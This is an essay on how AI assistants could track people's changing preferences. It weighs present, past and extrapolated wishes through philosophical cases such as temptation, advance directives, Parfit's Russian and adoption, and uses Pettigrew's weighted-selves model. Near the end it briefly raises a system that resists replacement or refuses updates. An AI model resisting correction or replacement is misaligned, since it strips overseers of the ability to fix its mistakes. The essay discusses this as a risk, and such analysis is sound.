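Theories of how a system can follow changing preferences usually judge it by what the person wants now. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide what to do for oneself partly by what one wanted ten years ago. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* similarly argues that respecting a patient's autonomy requires honoring only her current desires.

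Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, shows why this position is attractive with an example. Tom has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed selling but now mildly favors it. If only the strength of her preferences mattered, and not when she held them, Tom should keep the house, frustrating his sister today for the sake of a view she has given up.

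Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects one easy argument for this position, that a desire can't be satisfied once it is gone. A desire is satisfied if the desired event happens. If someone now wants to give money to Oxfam next year, the donation would satisfy that desire even if she had become too selfish to want it by then.

Temptation is a harder case for a system that follows a person's current preferences. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a person at 1:00 wants to spend five minutes on social media, but would rather not log on at all than spend thirty. At 1:05 he wants the full thirty, and by 1:31 he has returned to his original preferences. An assistant that follows his wishes at every moment lets him log on and then lets him stay, so he ends up with the outcome he ranked last both before and afterwards.

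Defenders of present preferences can reply that he never changed his values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that temptation interferes with acting on values that a person still holds, which is why he feels torn. Pettigrew compares two lifelong atheists who ask for a priest on their deathbeds. Bill asks because he is terrified. Brenda asks because she found God a few days before the accident that is killing her. Brenda's values have changed and Bill's probably haven't, so only Brenda's request clearly expresses what she values now. This distinction answers the objection, but it makes present values much harder to observe, since feedback would record the same request from both of them.

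### Earlier preferences

The best-developed case for putting earlier preferences first comes from medicine. A patient can write an advance directive, which sets out how doctors should treat her if she can no longer decide. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Agnieszka Jaworska considers a woman who identifies with her intellect and asks doctors not to prolong her life if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she no longer cares about her intellect, but she enjoys gardening and music.

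The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would follow the directive. He distinguished a person's interests in pleasant experiences, which lapse when she stops enjoying them, from her critical interests, which are fulfilled when what she values becomes a reality. A sailor who cares about his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, so it makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake even after he dies. Dworkin thought the woman's critical interests remain her most important ones, even though she can no longer understand them.

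Rebecca Dresser objected that a decision made today can affect only the present and the future, so there is no use in serving past interests. Dworkin's distinction answers this, because people can still satisfy a critical interest later. Jaworska's objection is harder to answer. A patient who can't plan her treatment may still value her family, and Jaworska argues that this is enough to give her present interests authority. Others can help her act on what she values.

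Dworkin's argument gives little support to an assistant that holds an ordinary user to her old preferences. He gives the earlier self authority because the later self has lost the capacity for autonomy, and a user who has merely changed her mind still has that capacity.

A promise might bind a person who is still fully competent. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) discusses Parfit's case of a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and tells her to regard him, if he does, as a different, corrupted man. In middle age he asks her to let him revoke it. Parfit thinks she may see herself as bound to the young man, who is no longer there to release her.

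Beck replies that if the two husbands are different enough that the older one cannot release his wife from her promise, the young one had no right to give away the older one's land. The same account of promising also holds that nobody can bind someone else by a promise. The wife has also aged about twenty years, so she may no longer be the person who made the promise. Parfit can answer that selves differ by degrees, so a promise can keep some of its force. But then the older husband also keeps some power to release her, and Beck sees no clear way to weigh that power against the promise.

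Alice faces a smaller version of the Russian's problem when she tells her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. I think the assistant can reasonably follow that instruction for an evening, when her later request probably comes from temptation. But holding her to it for twenty years would give her earlier preference far too much weight.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

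Pettigrew treats a person as a group made up of her successive selves. When she decides, her present self acts for the whole group, so she should use a weighted average of how much each self values an outcome. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, works through two versions of the adoption decision. The numbers measure how much the person values each life:

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
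| --- | --- | --- |
| Happy parent, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Anyone who doesn't adopt keeps their present values. Suppose the present self has a weight of ¾ and the future self ¼. For the happy parent, adoption is worth ¾·8 + ¼·128 = 38, while remaining childless is worth 12. For the unhappy parent, adoption is worth ¾·128 + ¼·12 = 99, while remaining childless is worth 120. The weighted average therefore favors adoption only in the happy case. The unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, but asking them at either time would give the wrong answer, because they end up with a life worth 12 by their later values.

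The exact weights hardly matter here, because the happy parent should adopt if the future self's weight is above about 3%, and the unhappy parent should not if it is above about 7%. The scale of the values matters much more. If the happy parent's later values were 0.4 and 12.8 instead of 4 and 128, the later self would rank the two lives as before, but adopting would be worth 9.2 and not adopting 12. The method therefore needs a common scale for the strength of feeling at different times, which comparisons between chatbot replies don't provide.

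Critics can also say that the weights will change, which seems to bring back the original problem. Pettigrew compares this with deciding for a group, where the person deciding should give every member some weight but needn't ask what weights the others would have chosen.

Past selves are the most disputed members of the group. Parfit wrote that as a young man he most wanted to be a poet, and that this desire did not depend on his continuing to have it. Many desires do depend on that, such as wanting to swim this afternoon, and an assistant can safely forget them. Pettigrew adds that a past self can earn some weight through sacrifice. In his example, Blandine gave up time with friends to practice music and to study for a job that would support it. She now wants to be a physicist, and her place at university depends on that work. Pettigrew thinks she has some obligation to the selves who did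 it, though a person may ignore a past self whose values she now finds morally abhorrent.

On the dial, a weight of ¾ on a present preference of 0.7 and ¼ on a past preference of 0.3 gives a setting of 0.6. An assistant that averages old and new answers to reduce noise might choose the same setting. If the developer could measure the present preference exactly, she would have no statistical reason to keep the old answers, but Pettigrew's reason for keeping them would still apply.

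Weighting preferences may still give no clear answer when making either choice leads a person to prefer the other. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. If she would regret either choice equally, her preferences offer no stable standard of what is better for her.

### What people would want if they knew more

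In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this means what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, wherever those improved wishes agreed. The AI would then follow a prediction of what improved versions of people would want. This is appealing for decisions that affect many generations, because it would correct today's mistakes without locking in today's values.

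Somebody still has to decide what counts as an improvement. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein face this problem in their work on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without removing options. They ask whether a person would approve of a nudge afterwards if she had all the evidence, unlimited time and no irrational habits of thought. In Pettigrew's example, a nudge leads someone to pay £200 a month into a pension instead of £140. Whether the improved version of this person approves depends on how much she cares about her retired self. Theorists disagree about whether caring less about the future is irrational, so the answer depends on which theory of rationality the designer builds in.

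Critics also doubt that improved people would agree. Yudkowsky's proposal partly allows for this by having the AI act only where their wishes converge. That reduces the danger of imposing one group's ideals on others, but it may leave the AI with little guidance. Even where the wishes converge, no one can observe them, so ordinary feedback could not correct a bad prediction of them.

### Agreed norms for a role

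Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, rather than anyone's preferences. An assistant, for example, would follow the standards of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate its standards. A manuscript assistant might then adapt its tone to the novelist's wishes but never tell her that a bad chapter is good, however much she came to want praise.

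This makes some changes of preference less important, because the role determines which ones matter. It also allows a standard to rule out some preferences altogether, whereas expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice, doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

But the people who agree on the norms also change their minds, so the system's target still changes. The advantage is that it changes through a public decision that people can contest, rather than through an unnoticed shift in what users click on. A fair negotiation is still hard to arrange when some of the people affected are children or not yet born. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their proposal as a research agenda, not a decisive argument, and developers would still need evidence about what users want within each role.

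### When is a change legitimate?

Most of these positions accept some changes of preference and reject others. Keswani and colleagues suggest reweighting the data when a change is legitimate and using methods that resist noise when answers merely vary. A developer must first tell the two cases apart. Three common tests are whether the person endorses the change on reflection, whether anyone manipulated her, and whether she had reasons for it.

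Pettigrew describes a case in which these tests disagree. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push someone who is firmly against adopting into doing it. The new parent comes to love the child, learns about the campaign and is glad it happened. If the values before and after are those of the happy parent, with the same weights:

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The person endorses the change afterwards | pass |
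| The person endorses it beforehand, by the values held then | fail |
| The person's weighted values favor it before and after | pass |
| Nobody manipulated the person | fail |
| The person had reasons to assess before changing | fail |

If the government had instead arranged honest conversations with adoptive families, and these had changed the person's mind, the same new values could have passed the tests for manipulation and reasons. The person would still have opposed adoption under their earlier values.

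When a system causes a change in someone's preferences, I would give the tests for manipulation and reasons priority over the person's later endorsement, because successful manipulation can produce that endorsement too. The same tests would be too strict for changes that nobody engineered. Parents don't usually come to love a child by assessing reasons, and an assistant that ignored their new priorities would serve them badly.

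Endorsement also depends on when the person is asked. Kanwal and Tran judge a course of events by the person's preferences at one chosen time, and acknowledge that choosing another time could change the verdict. The parent might be glad after one year and regretful after ten. They mention requiring endorsement over a whole period instead, which would catch some of these reversals but delay the verdict.

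### Societies that change for the worse

These problems are more serious when a system follows the preferences of a whole society. If most citizens came to favor persecuting a minority, an assistant that tracks public opinion would learn to help them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that human preferences are evidence about what alignment requires but not the final standard for it. It also points out that if a model resists a common prejudice, critics could accuse it of failing to represent human values. They would be right by the usual measure of dynamic regret, because the model would be far from the public's target.

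Locking a system into today's values has the opposite danger. In 1988, about 12% of Americans supported a right to same-sex marriage. An assistant fixed to that year's majority view would have disagreed with most Americans by 2016, and its developers could have described the change as moral decline. Anyone who judges future values by how far they are from today's will see every change as a decline. People who are confident that values have improved usually judge by present values too, which is why past generations look so mistaken to them.

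Collecting more opinions can't settle this dispute. A developer could fix a short list of prohibitions, such as helping with persecution, and let the system follow the public's preferences on everything else. That seems sensible to me, but the list would still reflect the judgment of the people who wrote it, and they might leave out a wrong that almost nobody in their time recognizes.

The preferences of past generations might also deserve some weight. A commenter on the forum essay *what we owe the past* thinks the reasons for respecting them are mainly practical. Societies may work better when people can expect others to try to carry out their wishes after they die. This is a good reason to honor wills but a weak reason to keep an assistant's moral views unchanged for a century.

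### Which mistakes can people undo?

Suppose the public moves from 0.3 to 0.7 and nobody knows whether this is moral progress. If it is, an assistant fixed at 0.3 loses 0.16 in every round. If it isn't, an assistant that has moved to 0.7 loses the same amount. Which mistake leads to the larger total loss then depends on how long each would last.

An updating assistant is easier to correct than a fixed one. If people decide they were wrong and go back to 0.3, an updating assistant follows them, but they would have to replace a fixed one. A company can replace a chatbot, but it may be impossible to replace a system that controls essential services or resists replacement. People can also decide later to stop an assistant from updating, but they can't make one start if it refuses all changes.

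This advantage disappears if the updating system has influenced people so much that they no longer want to go back, or if it acts on a temporary preference in a way that nobody can reverse.

Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, argues that people have a duty to preserve their own future agency, and that their future selves have a right to an open present. This suggests that an assistant should follow present wishes when the result is easy to undo, and wait or ask again when it isn't. An hour's delay would be enough for the man on social media, whose preferences return to normal by 1:31.

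Keeping options open isn't neutral between a person's selves, though. If the young Russian waits, he can still give the land away later, whereas giving it away now would be permanent. But he expects his ideals to fade, so if he waits long enough, the peasants will never get the land.
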